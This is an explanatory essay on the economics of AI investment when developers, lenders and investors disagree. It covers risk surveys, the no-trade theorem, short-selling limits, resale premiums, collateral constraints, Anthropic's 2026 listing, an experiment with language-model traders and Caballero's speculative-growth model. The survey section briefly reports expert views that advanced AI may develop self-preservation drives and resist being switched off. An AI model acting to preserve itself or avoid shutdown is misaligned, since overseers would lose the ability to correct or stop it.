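# Over-investment and over-commitment when developers and investors disagree about AI risk

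## What the disagreement is about, and what counts as too much investment

Companies that build advanced AI order chips, lease data centers and contract for electricity years before they know what their systems will earn. Investors who lend to them or buy their shares also have to guess at those earnings. Both groups have views on whether the systems could do damage that no company could pay for. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what happens when people with different beliefs trade and invest, and much of the argument about whether the AI boom has gone too far draws on that work.

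### Returns and harm

One disagreement is about whether revenue from AI will cover what companies spend to build it. Bank of America asked 169 fund managers a version of this question in November 2026. According to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*, a record net 38% said companies were overinvesting in AI (the share who said so minus the share who held the opposite view). That same month, Morgan Stanley strategists wrote that the spending boom could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk".

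Someone can doubt the returns on AI investment without doubting the technology. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* leaves open whether AI will transform society and addresses only whether the companies can pay their bills. Rivals with near-identical products may cut prices until nobody earns much. Users would then get most of the benefit and lenders very little.

The other disagreement is over how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Most researchers give estimates closer to LeCun's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean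 is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

Much depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a far lower threshold, such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. In 18 of 24 areas of risk, they put the chance of harm on that scale within five years at 10% or more.

A person can be optimistic about AI revenue and pessimistic about AI risk. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and plans for revenue that multiplies every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records that he has also put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10–25%. By September 2026 he no longer favored giving a single estimate. In the interview covered in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he called the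 chance very low if companies and governments take the right path and possibly above 10% if they take the wrong one. On that view, two people who agree about the danger of each path can still give different overall estimates because they disagree about which path the industry will take.

The investor Roger McNamee holds the opposite view on both questions. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026), he dismisses rogue AI and warns of a bubble that threatens global financial stability. Many executives in Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) are optimistic on both counts, with 98% expecting AI to benefit their own company and 90% expecting it to be a net positive for society.

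People who are pessimistic about both AI's financial returns and its safety are harder to identify, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes close. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that AI may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are putting in. He also signed the March 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, partly for fear of losing control of the systems. These views are compatible, because a product can be too unreliable to sell at a profit and still be dangerous.

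### How wide the gaps are

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Experts in the other cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives toward self-preservation. "AGI" here means AI that does science better than the best human scientists.

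| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The last row is surprising because 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about the risks, even though 43% agreed that the risks are overstated. So these experts disagree mostly about how large the risks are, and few think the subject is a waste of time.

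Field suspects that skeptics have not encountered the arguments about AI risk. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing another such term, "instrumental convergence", and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, and worried people may read more about safety because they are worried. About one in ten of those invited took part, and the safety researchers, around ten people, came mostly from a single fellowship program. Field collected the answers before the advances of 2026, so the row on AGI timelines is probably the most out of date.

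In April 2026, Just Capital, a nonprofit that polls Americans about corporate conduct, compared 105 executives, about 100 institutional investors and 1,000 US adults.

| | Executives | Investors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI a net positive for society within five years, fall 2025 | 93% | 80% | 58% |
| The same, April 2026 | 90% | 76% | 70% |

The investors' figure had reached 94% in January 2026 before it fell. With about a hundred respondents, sampling error alone is around eight points either way, so the drop from 80% to 76% means little, while the fall from 94% is harder to attribute to chance. The public sample excluded adults who neither use AI nor are interested in it, which presumably makes public opinion of AI look more favorable than it is.

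People who call AI "net positive" can also be quite afraid of it. Someone who sees a 5% chance of disaster but expects large gains otherwise can honestly give that answer. All three groups ranked safety and security as their top concern about AI, but they disagreed about how much to spend on it. Majorities of the public (59%) and of investors (56%) wanted companies to put more than 5% of their AI investment, excluding infrastructure, into safety, while 54% of executives thought that up to 5% was appropriate.

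### Different starting points or different evidence

Surveys of this kind show that people differ but not why, and the analysis below depends on the reason. A *prior* is the probability a person assigns before seeing a given piece of evidence, and a *common prior* is one that everyone shares. *Private evidence* is information that one party has and others lack, such as a developer's unpublished test results. *Shared evidence* is information that everyone has and knows the others have. In the strict sense, *belief disagreement* exists only when people still assign different probabilities to the same event after learning what the others think.

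If people disagreed only because they had different private evidence, informed people would bet against each other very little. Suppose an employee of an AI company offers an outsider some shares at $100, a price the outsider thought fair. The employee has seen the internal figures and would rather have the $100, so the shares are probably worth less, and the outsider declines. If the employee cuts the price to $90, the outsider has the same reason to be suspicious.

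Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, turned this suspicion into the no-trade theorem. They illustrate it with a bet between two traders, whom we can take to be a developer and an investor betting on whether AI revenue will cover the spending. There are five possible findings about the industry, and both traders start from these probabilities:

| Finding | Revenue covers spending | Revenue falls short |
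|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Each party has private evidence. The developer can use its evidence to distinguish "1 or 2", "3 or 4", and "5", while the investor can distinguish "1", "2 or 3", and "4 or 5". They bet $1 on whether revenue will cover spending, with the developer betting that it will.

Suppose finding 3 is true. The developer knows only that the finding is 3 or 4. Those rows have a total probability of 0.30, and revenue covers spending in 0.20 of that, which makes the chance two-thirds. The investor knows only that the finding is 2 or 3, and in those rows the chance that revenue falls short is also two-thirds. Both therefore want to bet. They still do after thinking one step ahead, because the developer can check that the investor would accept under either 3 or 4, and so learns nothing from the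 acceptance. They turn the bet down only when both reason all the way through.

1. An investor who saw finding 1 would refuse, since revenue then falls short only one time in five.
2. A developer who knows "1 or 2" and meets a willing investor can therefore rule out 1. That leaves 2, where the developer wins one time in four, so this developer refuses.
3. From the other end, a developer who saw finding 5 would refuse. An investor who knows "4 or 5" and meets a willing developer infers 4, where the investor wins one time in four, and refuses as well.
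4. The developer who knows "3 or 4" now sees that the investor would accept only under 3. There the odds are even and the bet is worth nothing. Anyone with the slightest dislike of risk turns it down.

The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, after the private evidence arrives, it is *common knowledge* that some trade is acceptable to all the traders and makes at least one of them better off (everybody knows this, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end). Then they could have signed a contract beforehand to carry out that trade in exactly those circumstances and otherwise do nothing. But the theorem assumes that the traders had already made every mutually beneficial deal, so no such contract was left to sign.

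That starting position is the first assumption, and it removes any need to trade for insurance. The traders must also be risk-averse or risk-neutral, and it must be common knowledge that the trade is possible and acceptable to all. They must also agree on how to read evidence. Morris, in *Trade and Information*, distinguishes this last condition from a common prior, which is a stronger assumption than the theorem needs. Two traders may differ on how likely AI is to pay off, provided they agree how probable a given sales figure would be if it does and if it does not. They will bet on their difference once, at the start, and private evidence will then give them no reason to trade again.

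The common-knowledge condition is hard for real people to meet. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the model assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, and so doesn't explain how prices form. That objection is fair if the theorem is meant to describe markets, but it matters less if the theorem is used as a benchmark for working out which assumption has failed.

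People trade AI shares in great volume, so at least one assumption of the no-trade theorem must fail. Some trades don't come from disagreement. An employee paid in stock sells to spread the risk, a pension fund needs cash, or an investor hedges another position. Otherwise the likely causes are different priors that people have not finished betting on, or different readings of the same news. Milgrom and Stokey show that even a public announcement sets off trade if people disagree about how strongly it favors one outcome over another. Suppose an AI company's sales double. One trader thinks this is three times as likely in a sound boom as in an unsound one. Another suspects that suppliers are lending customers the money to buy, and thinks it is equally likely in both. The first trader now buys shares from the second.

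Trading volume alone is not enough to distinguish these motives. In Bank of America's November survey, the net share of managers holding more technology stock than their benchmark fell from 37% to 12%, the steepest monthly drop since June 2006. Other investors bought the stock these managers sold, and neither group had to give its reasons.

### Over-investment and over-commitment

*Over-investment* means spending more on a project than its expected benefits justify. Because people's expectations differ, whether a given amount is too much depends on whose expectations are used. *Over-commitment* means binding oneself to spending or a course of action that is hard to reverse, when waiting would have been worth more.

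For example, a data center might cost 60 to build today and be worth 100 if demand arrives and nothing if it does not. A company that waits a year would know whether demand had arrived, but construction would then cost 70.

| Chance of demand | Expected gain from building now | Expected gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | 15 |
| 70% | 10 | 21 |
| 95% | 35 | 28.5 |

People may judge the same building differently because they disagree about the chance of demand. Someone who puts that chance below 60% will call building now over-investment. Someone who puts it between 60% and about 86% will consider the project worth its cost but call signing today over-commitment. Someone who puts it higher will consider delay the mistake.

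*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes Amodei on the danger to a developer if growth comes a year late, or if revenue multiplies by five in a year instead of ten: "then you go bankrupt". For example, a company with revenue of 1 that expects 10 next year, and orders computing power worth 8, cannot pay for it if revenue reaches only 5. If the company had been free to cancel the order, it would have survived the same bad forecast.

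Disagreement over harm also affects whether a project looks worth building. Suppose the data center in the 95% row adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that costs other people 100,000. The expected harm is 10, and the project still has an expected net benefit of 25. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 100 and the project is a net loss for society, though the builder's expected profit is unchanged.

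All of these judgements are *ex ante*, meaning that they depend on what people believed when they made the decision. A judgement *ex post* depends on what happened afterwards, and the two can easily differ. Suppose the builder with good grounds for putting the chance of demand at 95% goes ahead, and demand doesn't arrive. The builder loses 60, but the decision was sound, because twenty unrelated projects on the same terms would on average produce nineteen successes and a total gain of 700. A builder with good grounds for only 50% who goes ahead makes a bad decision, even if demand arrives and the project gains 40.

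A loss is still evidence about whose beliefs were better. If a view that gave a 95% chance of success and one that gave 50% seemed equally credible beforehand, a failure is ten times as likely under the second view and raises its probability from 1/2 to 10/11. But demand for all AI data centers will probably rise or fall together, so the boom as a whole is closer to one trial than to many independent ones.

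Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man?*, took the market slump of November 2026 as a sign that the bubble had finally popped, and pointed to a fall of around 61% in the shares of Oracle, which had signed a large deal with OpenAI. The fall shows that people who bought at the top lost money. Marcus's warnings from 2023 about price wars and thin profits are better evidence of whether the builders decided badly, because the builders could have weighed them before they signed.

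## The view that disagreement itself inflates prices and investment

The data center in the earlier example costs 60 and will be worth either 100 or nothing. At even odds, it would lose 10 on average. Investors who disagree about AI can still bid enough to get it built, even if they all accept those odds. In the late 1970s, economists explained how this can happen, starting with a market in which pessimists cannot bet against an asset.

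### When pessimists cannot sell short

An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can bet against it by *short selling*, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. The investor makes money if the price has fallen by then. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller described how optimists set the price when investors can't sell short, because pessimists can do nothing to lower it beyond refusing to own the share.

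Disagreement alone isn't enough to inflate prices. Caballero's 2026 MIT lecture slides, *Bubbles and Speculation*, compare the same market with and without short selling. Suppose half the traders expect an asset to pay 70 and half expect 30, while the correct figure is 50. Because traders dislike risk, each wants a discount of 5 for every unit they hold. The supply is one unit per trader.

With short selling, the price is 45. Each optimist wants to hold five units, since (70 − 45)/5 = 5, and each pessimist wants to be short three. The average is one unit per trader, and the price is the same as if everyone had expected 50. Without short selling, everyone's expectations stay the same, but the pessimists hold nothing, so each optimist has to hold two units. To do that, optimists want a discount of 10 from the 70 they expect, so the price rises to 60.

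*The Macroeconomics of Financial Speculation* (Simsek, 2021) reviews the research that followed. Prices can be too high even when investors can sell short, if doing so costs more than buying. The empirical studies mostly support Miller. Investors usually cannot short real estate, which makes it hard for anyone who thinks there are too many data centers to bet against them.

### Paying for the chance to resell

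Miller's optimists pay no more than they think the asset is worth, but Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that buyers may pay more if they expect to resell it.

The data center will be worth either 100 or nothing. Before anyone finds out which, investors see a public signal, perhaps a set of figures on AI adoption, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Type A investors think the signal is highly informative, and put the chance of a payout at 90% after good news and 10% after bad news. Type B investors think it is uninformative and stay at 50%. Nobody can sell short, investors are indifferent to risk, the interest rate is zero, and many investors of each type have enough money to buy.

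| | Worth to A if held | Worth to B if held | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| After good news | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| After bad news | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Before the news | 50 | 50 | 70 |

Before the news, a type A investor plans to keep the asset if the news is good and sell it to B for 50 if it is bad, which is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70. A type B investor plans to sell to A for 90 if the news is good and keep the asset if it is bad, which is also worth 70. Competition pushes the price to 70, even though both types expect only 50 from holding the asset to the end. The extra 20 is a *speculative premium*, the part of the price that buyers pay only for the chance to resell later to someone more optimistic. Each type knows what the other believes and thinks the other misreads the signal.

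The premium depends on the ban on short selling. If B could bet against the asset after good news as easily as A could buy it, the price might settle halfway between their valuations, at 70. After bad news it might settle at 30. These prices average 50, so there would be no premium.

When new optimists keep arriving, small errors compound. In Caballero's version of the model, an asset earns 1 a year, the interest rate is 5%, and the correct price is 20. Each year's buyers overestimate the next change in earnings by 2% and have accurate beliefs about everything after that. They would pay 20.4 to hold the asset forever. But they also know that next year's buyers will make the same mistake about the following year, so the price is 1.02/(0.05 − 0.02) = 34. At an interest rate of 4%, it would be 51. The price is too sensitive to these assumptions for the model to be a good tool for estimating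 how overpriced a real company is, but the model does show that mild optimism can push prices far above the correct level.

The model requires investors to keep switching between optimism and pessimism. José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong (2003) attributed this switching to overconfidence, which leads investors to put too much weight on their own information. Whoever last received encouraging information becomes the optimist and buys. Scheinkman and Xiong's theory therefore predicts heavy trading along with high prices, as in many historical booms.

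Investors' opinions of AI companies change quickly. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion in early October 2026. Their estimates fell to about $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing later that month, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on November 5. Some of that decline was a response to real information about the company's finances. But the right to resell shares to whoever is most optimistic at the time is worth more when valuations swing more from month to month.

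### What counts as a bubble

Scheinkman and Xiong use the term *speculative bubble* for a price higher than any investor would pay to hold the asset permanently. The price of 70 in the data center example is a bubble by this definition, but Miller's price of 60 isn't, because the optimists expect the asset to pay 70. Most people who talk about an AI bubble mean something looser. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) lists several other definitions, and the main ones are below.

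| Kind of bubble | What someone would have to show |
|---|---|
| Price above fundamental value | Expected cash flows, reasonably discounted, add up to less than the price |
| Speculative bubble | Even the most optimistic investor would pay less if forbidden to resell |
| Rational bubble | Part of the price rests on resale alone, and investors' expectations are consistent |
| Credit bubble | Borrowing and speculation feed each other after a real innovation |
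| Explosive prices | Statistical tests find that prices are accelerating in an unsustainable way |

A rational bubble can form without disagreement among investors. If investors require a 5% return, they will pay $20 for something with no earnings as long as they expect to sell it for $21 next year. Caballero's model of the AI boom, in which high valuations fund the growth that later justifies them, has no bubble in the first sense.

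Wang and Chen conclude that AI has bubbles in some places and not others. They are most suspicious of highly valued private developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects, and least suspicious of established suppliers with large earnings. Miller's argument fits that pattern, since private companies and buildings are the hardest assets to short. But they are also the hardest to value, so the pattern might look similar even if short selling didn't matter.

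### From share prices to construction

Overpriced shares could just move money from buyers to sellers. For them to cause over-investment, somebody has to build something because of the price.

Economists often describe this using *Tobin's q*, the market value of an asset divided by the cost of making another one. The data center costs 60 to build. If investors will pay 70, q is about 1.17, and a builder can build and sell one for a profit of 10. If they will pay only 50, q is about 0.83 and nobody builds. At the price of 70, the builder and buyers together can expect to lose 10, whether A or B is right about the signal. Economists call this *belief-neutral inefficiency*, meaning waste under every participant's beliefs and every weighted average of them.

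A company can do the same thing by issuing shares and keeping the building. If investors value the finished project at 70, the founders can sell six-sevenths of the company for the 60 they need. They keep the remaining seventh at no cost and expect it to be worth about 7. If investors valued the project at 50, selling the whole company wouldn't cover the cost.

The managers' own beliefs matter, and Simsek's review considers two extreme cases. Managers who care about today's share price build whatever investors are overpaying for, even if they privately think it's a mistake. Managers who care only about the long run and see that the price is too high should ignore it when choosing projects. They could issue shares and leave the money in the bank. Even then, cheap capital can increase building, because it lets a company finance projects it previously couldn't. Studies of Japan in the late 1980s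 and of US internet companies in the late 1990s found that overvaluation raised investment.

Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026 shows how much money can pass through this channel. The company raised more than $107 billion, including about $26 billion from private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that it had committed to about $895 billion of computing capacity and infrastructure.

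Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares at $83 each. Trading opened at $111.50, a price at which those shares would have raised about $27 billion more. So the most excited buyers on the first day paid other investors, not Anthropic. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether $83 was already too much.

### How borrowing gives optimists more weight

Optimists can set the price only if they can afford to buy. John Geanakoplos, an economist at Yale, studied how this depends on the *margin* lenders require, which is the share of the price that buyers have to pay with their own money. Geanakoplos (2010) found that the average margin on a large group of American mortgage securities was about 6% in 2006 and over 80% in 2009. A dollar of the buyer's own money buys nearly $17 of securities at a 6% margin, but only $1.25 at an 80% margin.

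Suppose optimists have 20 between them and want an asset that they think is worth 80. Lenders are less optimistic and will lend only what they could recover in the worst case they consider possible. If that amount is 40, the optimists can bid up to 60. If bad news then convinces lenders that they might recover only 10, the optimists can bid only 30, even if they still think the asset is worth 80.

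Short-term debt adds to the danger. He and Xiong show in *Debt Financing in Asset Markets* that optimistic borrowers may be unable to renew their loans if bad news widens the gap between their beliefs and their lenders'.

Optimists also lose influence when they lose money, with or without debt. Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, bets heavily on AI. The German article *65 Prozent Verlust* reports that the fund lost about 65% in the third quarter of 2026 and that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, had to rescue it. Its assets fell from a peak of $45 billion in the summer to around $10 billion in November. Aschenbrenner is still very optimistic and has about half of the remaining money in Anthropic, but the fund can buy less than a quarter of what it could at its peak. He says he spends half of each day with finance people who think AI is already finished, and the other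 half with people in San Francisco who expect it to take their jobs within a year.

### Which optimists lenders restrain

In *Belief Disagreements and Collateral Constraints*, Simsek (2013) found that lenders restrain some kinds of optimism much more than others. In the model, optimists buy an asset with money borrowed from pessimists and pledge the asset as security. If the asset turns out to be worth less than the debt, the borrower hands it over and owes nothing more.

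The table below uses Simsek's example, with the values multiplied by 100. The asset will be worth between 50 and 150. The two optimists are equally optimistic on average but for different reasons.

| | Bad outcome (50–83) | Normal outcome (83–117) | Good outcome (117–150) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100 |
| Optimist about the downside | 13% | 43% | 43% | 110 |
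| Optimist about the upside | 33% | 3% | 63% | 110 |

Suppose each kind of optimist is in a separate market, with 25 to spend and as much credit as lenders will give on terms the optimist will accept. If the optimists think a bad outcome is unlikely, the price is about 101, barely more than the lender's valuation. If they accept the lender's odds of a bad outcome but expect more from the other outcomes, the price is about 107.

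The model sets the interest rate on safe loans at zero, so a lender lends the amount it expects to get back. If a borrower promises to repay 80, the lender expects to get back 75.5 on average after allowing for default, and lends that amount. A borrower who is optimistic about the downside thinks default is unlikely and expects to repay 78.2, so the loan seems to carry 3.6% interest. A borrower who is optimistic about the upside agrees with the lender about default and expects to repay 75.5, so the loan seems to carry no interest. The upside optimist is therefore willing to take a larger loan and bid more for the asset.

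Simsek derives a formula for the price:

price = (chance of default × asset's average value in default) + (chance of no default × asset's average value otherwise)

The lender's beliefs determine everything in this formula except the last term, which is the optimist's estimate. With optimists about the upside, the promised repayment is about 90. The lender puts the chance of default at 40% and the average value in that case at 70, while the optimist expects 132 if there is no default. The result is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 132, or about 107. With optimists about the downside, the promised repayment is about 80 and the result is 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 116, or about 101.

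More disagreement between lenders and borrowers raises the price if it is about outcomes in which the loan is repaid, and lowers the price if it is about outcomes in which the loan isn't repaid. This qualifies Miller's claim that wider disagreement tends to increase overpricing when pessimists can't sell short.

Allowing short selling doesn't remove the effect. A short seller has to return the borrowed shares and may be unable to do so if the price soars. Owners who expect a boom therefore charge more to lend their shares, and pessimists find it hardest to bet against the shares when the disagreement is about how good things could get.

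### Applying this to data center debt

A lender to a data center gets the same repayment whether AI turns out to be a decent business or transforms the economy. So a developer who hopes for a transformation can borrow from a lender who finds the idea absurd, as long as they agree on how likely the building is to stand half-empty. This kind of optimism is common in AI. Analysts expect Anthropic to earn revenue of about $132 billion in 2027, while Aschenbrenner considers an annual rate of $1 trillion plausible. A lender doesn't have to decide who is right, because either figure might be enough to pay the rent on a data center.

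If the developer and the lender disagree about whether demand will cover the debt, however, the lender asks for more money up front, and the project may not go ahead. There were signs of this kind of worry in 2026. According to Caballero's slides, large technology companies issued $100 billion in bonds early in the year, and investors demanded record amounts of credit default swaps, a form of insurance against a borrower's failure to pay.

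Simsek's model doesn't fit those bonds very well. A large technology company can repay its lenders from the income of its whole business, so the lenders don't have to rely on what one data center would sell for. The model fits better when a smaller company borrows against a single building and its lenders can recover only that building and its lease.

It also assumes that lenders know what they are lending against. In a model by Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale (2000), banks can't see how borrowers invest the money. A borrower who buys our data center for 70, entirely on credit, gains 30 if it succeeds. If it fails, the bank takes the loss. Such borrowers will overpay even if everybody has the same beliefs, so a boom with reckless borrowing wasn't necessarily caused by disagreement.

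### Who can bet against an AI developer

While Anthropic was private, pessimists had very little they could sell to bet against it. Crypto traders could use a contract that followed estimates of the company's value, but its exchange capped the total at $7.5 million, less than a thousandth of 1% of Anthropic's estimated value. Protos' *Crypto traders paid 8,700% annualized fees to bet on Anthropic* found that eager optimists pushed the contract's price 13.6% above the estimate. Over one weekend in May 2026, people betting on a rise paid people betting on a fall more than 15% of the size of their positions. Such payments are consistent with a shortage of people willing to bet against the optimists, although crypto traders using borrowed money are not typical investors.

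At least at first, the listing did less than one might expect to help pessimists bet against Anthropic. The fund manager Dan Niles tried to short the shares on their first day of trading, when they were up about 30%, and again the next morning, but he could find none to borrow either time, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's 20X Sales Valuation Makes Samsung And Hynix Look Like Bargains*.

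Pessimists gained another way to bet on November 23, when trading in options on Anthropic began. They could now buy a *put*, the right to sell shares at a fixed price, which gains value if the shares fall. CNA's *Anthropic options post solid debut, trailing SpaceX record* reported about 500,000 contracts by mid-afternoon, split evenly between puts and *calls*, which gain value if the shares rise. The options weren't cheap, because their prices allowed for share moves of about 6% a day. Short sellers were also finding shares to borrow, as the headline *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* indicates.

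If the price had been high mainly because pessimists couldn't bet against the shares, it should have fallen once they could. It did close below $83 on November 24, but by December 4 it had reached $126. That counts against a simple version of Miller's argument, though there was a lot of other news in those two weeks. According to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie*, analysts had begun recommending the shares, and index funds would soon have to buy them.

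Only about 9% of Anthropic's 13.7 billion shares could trade freely, partly because early investors had signed *lock-up* agreements not to sell for a set period. Owners who turn pessimistic during a lock-up can't push the price down by selling, and neither can outsiders who are unable to sell short. Up to 303 million more shares are due to become tradable on December 15, which would increase the tradable supply by about a quarter. Miller's argument implies that this increase should lower the price, unless traders have already allowed for it.

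The trading also looks a little like what Harrison and Kreps described. Investors traded 3.3 billion shares in the first 11 days, enough for every freely tradable share to change hands nearly three times. Analysts' recent price targets ranged from $90 to $300. But someone who buys a share to sell it to an index fund a week later is also paying for the chance to resell, even without disagreeing with anyone about AI.

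Investors who can bet against a company may still wait. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier modeled traders who know that an asset is overpriced but not when others will act on it. Suppose a share is 15% too expensive and a short position costs 1% a month to hold. Betting against it this month pays only if the chance of a correction in that time is above about 6%. A trader who expects the boom to last several more months will stay out, or even buy.

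OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had delayed its listing to deal with safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reported that OpenAI doesn't plan to list until next year. Pessimists can short listed companies that depend on AI spending, and Equibles' *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November* shows that many did. Shorting these companies is an imperfect substitute for shorting OpenAI, since a chip supplier can do well while one of its customers fails.

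### An experiment with AI traders

Researchers can't see what every trader in a real market believes. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) avoided this problem by building markets in which every trader was a language model that had to state its price forecasts before placing orders.

Most markets had 20 traders running on the same model, and others had 24 split between two models. Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and trading lasted 20 rounds. Cash earned 5% per round, and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal chance, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. The traders knew the odds. They could not sell short or buy on credit.

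Ouyang and Sui measured disagreement as the spread (standard deviation) of the traders' average forecasts at the start of each round. When the spread was one unit wider, the value of shares traded in that round was about 217 units higher. This effect was statistically significant (t = 2.77) and large, given that all the shares in a 20-trader market were worth 1,120 at the correct price.

Since the traders all knew what the shares would pay, their forecasts differed mostly over what other traders would do. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether such disagreement goes with heavy trading, but a much weaker test of whether disagreement causes overpricing. Every market banned short selling, so the results can't be compared with those from markets that allowed it.

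The size of the bubbles depended heavily on the model. Prices were typically 10 or 11 units away from the correct 14 in markets of GPT-4o Mini or Llama 3.1 70B traders. Under the same ban, they stayed very close to 14 in markets of DeepSeek V3 or the newer Llama 3.3 70B. The traders also tended to expect recent price rises to continue, and prompts that discouraged such habits made the bubbles smaller. Shared enthusiasm for a rising price may therefore explain more of the overpricing than disagreement does. According to Simsek's review, trend-following starts a boom, and disagreement produces the trading and borrowing that usually go with it.

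### Spending that comes from earnings

Companies fund much of their AI spending from earnings, and a company that pays for a data center with its own profits doesn't need investors to overpay for its shares. Wang and Chen point to the strong balance sheets of the large cloud companies. Even Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $9 billion on computing, according to The Block's *Hypercall to launch first Anthropic-linked pre-IPO options market* (2026).

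However, earnings can themselves depend on optimistic investors. Nvidia took in $75.2 billion from data centers in a single quarter, all of it investment by other companies. If some of those customers pay with money from overpriced shares or generous loans, part of Nvidia's cash flow also depends on investor optimism. A company's future bills also affect how much it relies on investors. Anthropic has about $70 billion of computing commitments due within 12 months, roughly what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate before paying for anything else. It can meet them without selling more shares if revenue keeps growing or if it draws on its $131.8 billion of liquid funds, much of which came from investors.

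Share prices can also influence managers who don't need to raise money. In the case Simsek describes, a manager who wants a high share price now will build what investors want to see, and can pay for it with last year's profits. Outsiders can't easily tell this manager from one who sincerely expects the project to be profitable. If the manager is sincere, any over-investment comes from the manager's own optimism, and making the shares easier to short would do little to stop it.

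The disagreement view therefore explains more about developers and data center builders that depend on outside funding than about the big cloud companies. Those companies account for a large part of the boom. Caballero puts the planned 2026 capital spending of the four largest at over $600 billion.

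## The view that an excessive boom can leave lasting gains

In the earlier example, investors paid 70 for a data center that would return 50 on average. They can expect to lose money, but the building will still be there. Some economists think that what a boom leaves behind can be worth more than what it wasted. John Maynard Keynes took this view of the late 1920s. He conceded in 1931 that some of the investment had been ill-judged, but had no doubt that the world "was enormously enriched by the constructions" of those years.

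Caballero (2026) opens *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* with that passage and asks when it could be true of AI. The account below follows the July 2026 revision.

### How a mistake can have permanent effects

Normally, each extra machine adds less to output than the last, because there are only so many workers to use it. AI capital, such as a data center running trained models, does workers' tasks, so it adds to the supply of labor. In Caballero's model, output is

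Y = A × Kc^α × N^(1−α), with N = 1 + γKℓ

Here Kc is conventional capital and N is effective labor, which is the human workforce, set at 1 by Caballero, plus γ units of labor for every unit of AI capital Kℓ. For a while, companies can add machines and AI labor together, and the return on capital stops falling. It starts to fall again when they run out of data, power or tasks to hand over to AI.

The income from AI labor goes to the people who own the capital. Caballero assumes that owners save more as they get richer, so they accept a lower interest rate. In the long run that rate is ρ/(1 + θW), where W is their wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake.

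The economy can settle wherever capital earns exactly what its owners require to cover wear and interest. The table applies Caballero's formulas to the numbers in his example, which he chose to illustrate the model, not to match any real economy. Both income columns are per 100 units of capital.

| Capital stock | Income it pays | Income owners require | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 9.11 | 9.11 | Low steady state, without AI |
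| 1.19 | 8.90 | 9.04 | Companies begin to use AI |
| 1.28 | 8.90 | 8.90 | Threshold |
| 1.44 | 8.90 | 8.68 | AI reaches its limit |
| 1.53 | 8.56 | 8.56 | High steady state |

With correct beliefs, an economy below 1.28 returns to 1.15, and one above 1.28 moves to 1.53. Caballero finds that investors who look ahead correctly won't bid up prices enough in the low state to start the building that leads to the richer economy. Any price that high eventually leaves capital owners with nothing to consume or relies on gains that never arrive. The proof needs some assumptions about how prices and capital move far from the steady states, which Caballero checks in the example but doesn't derive in general.

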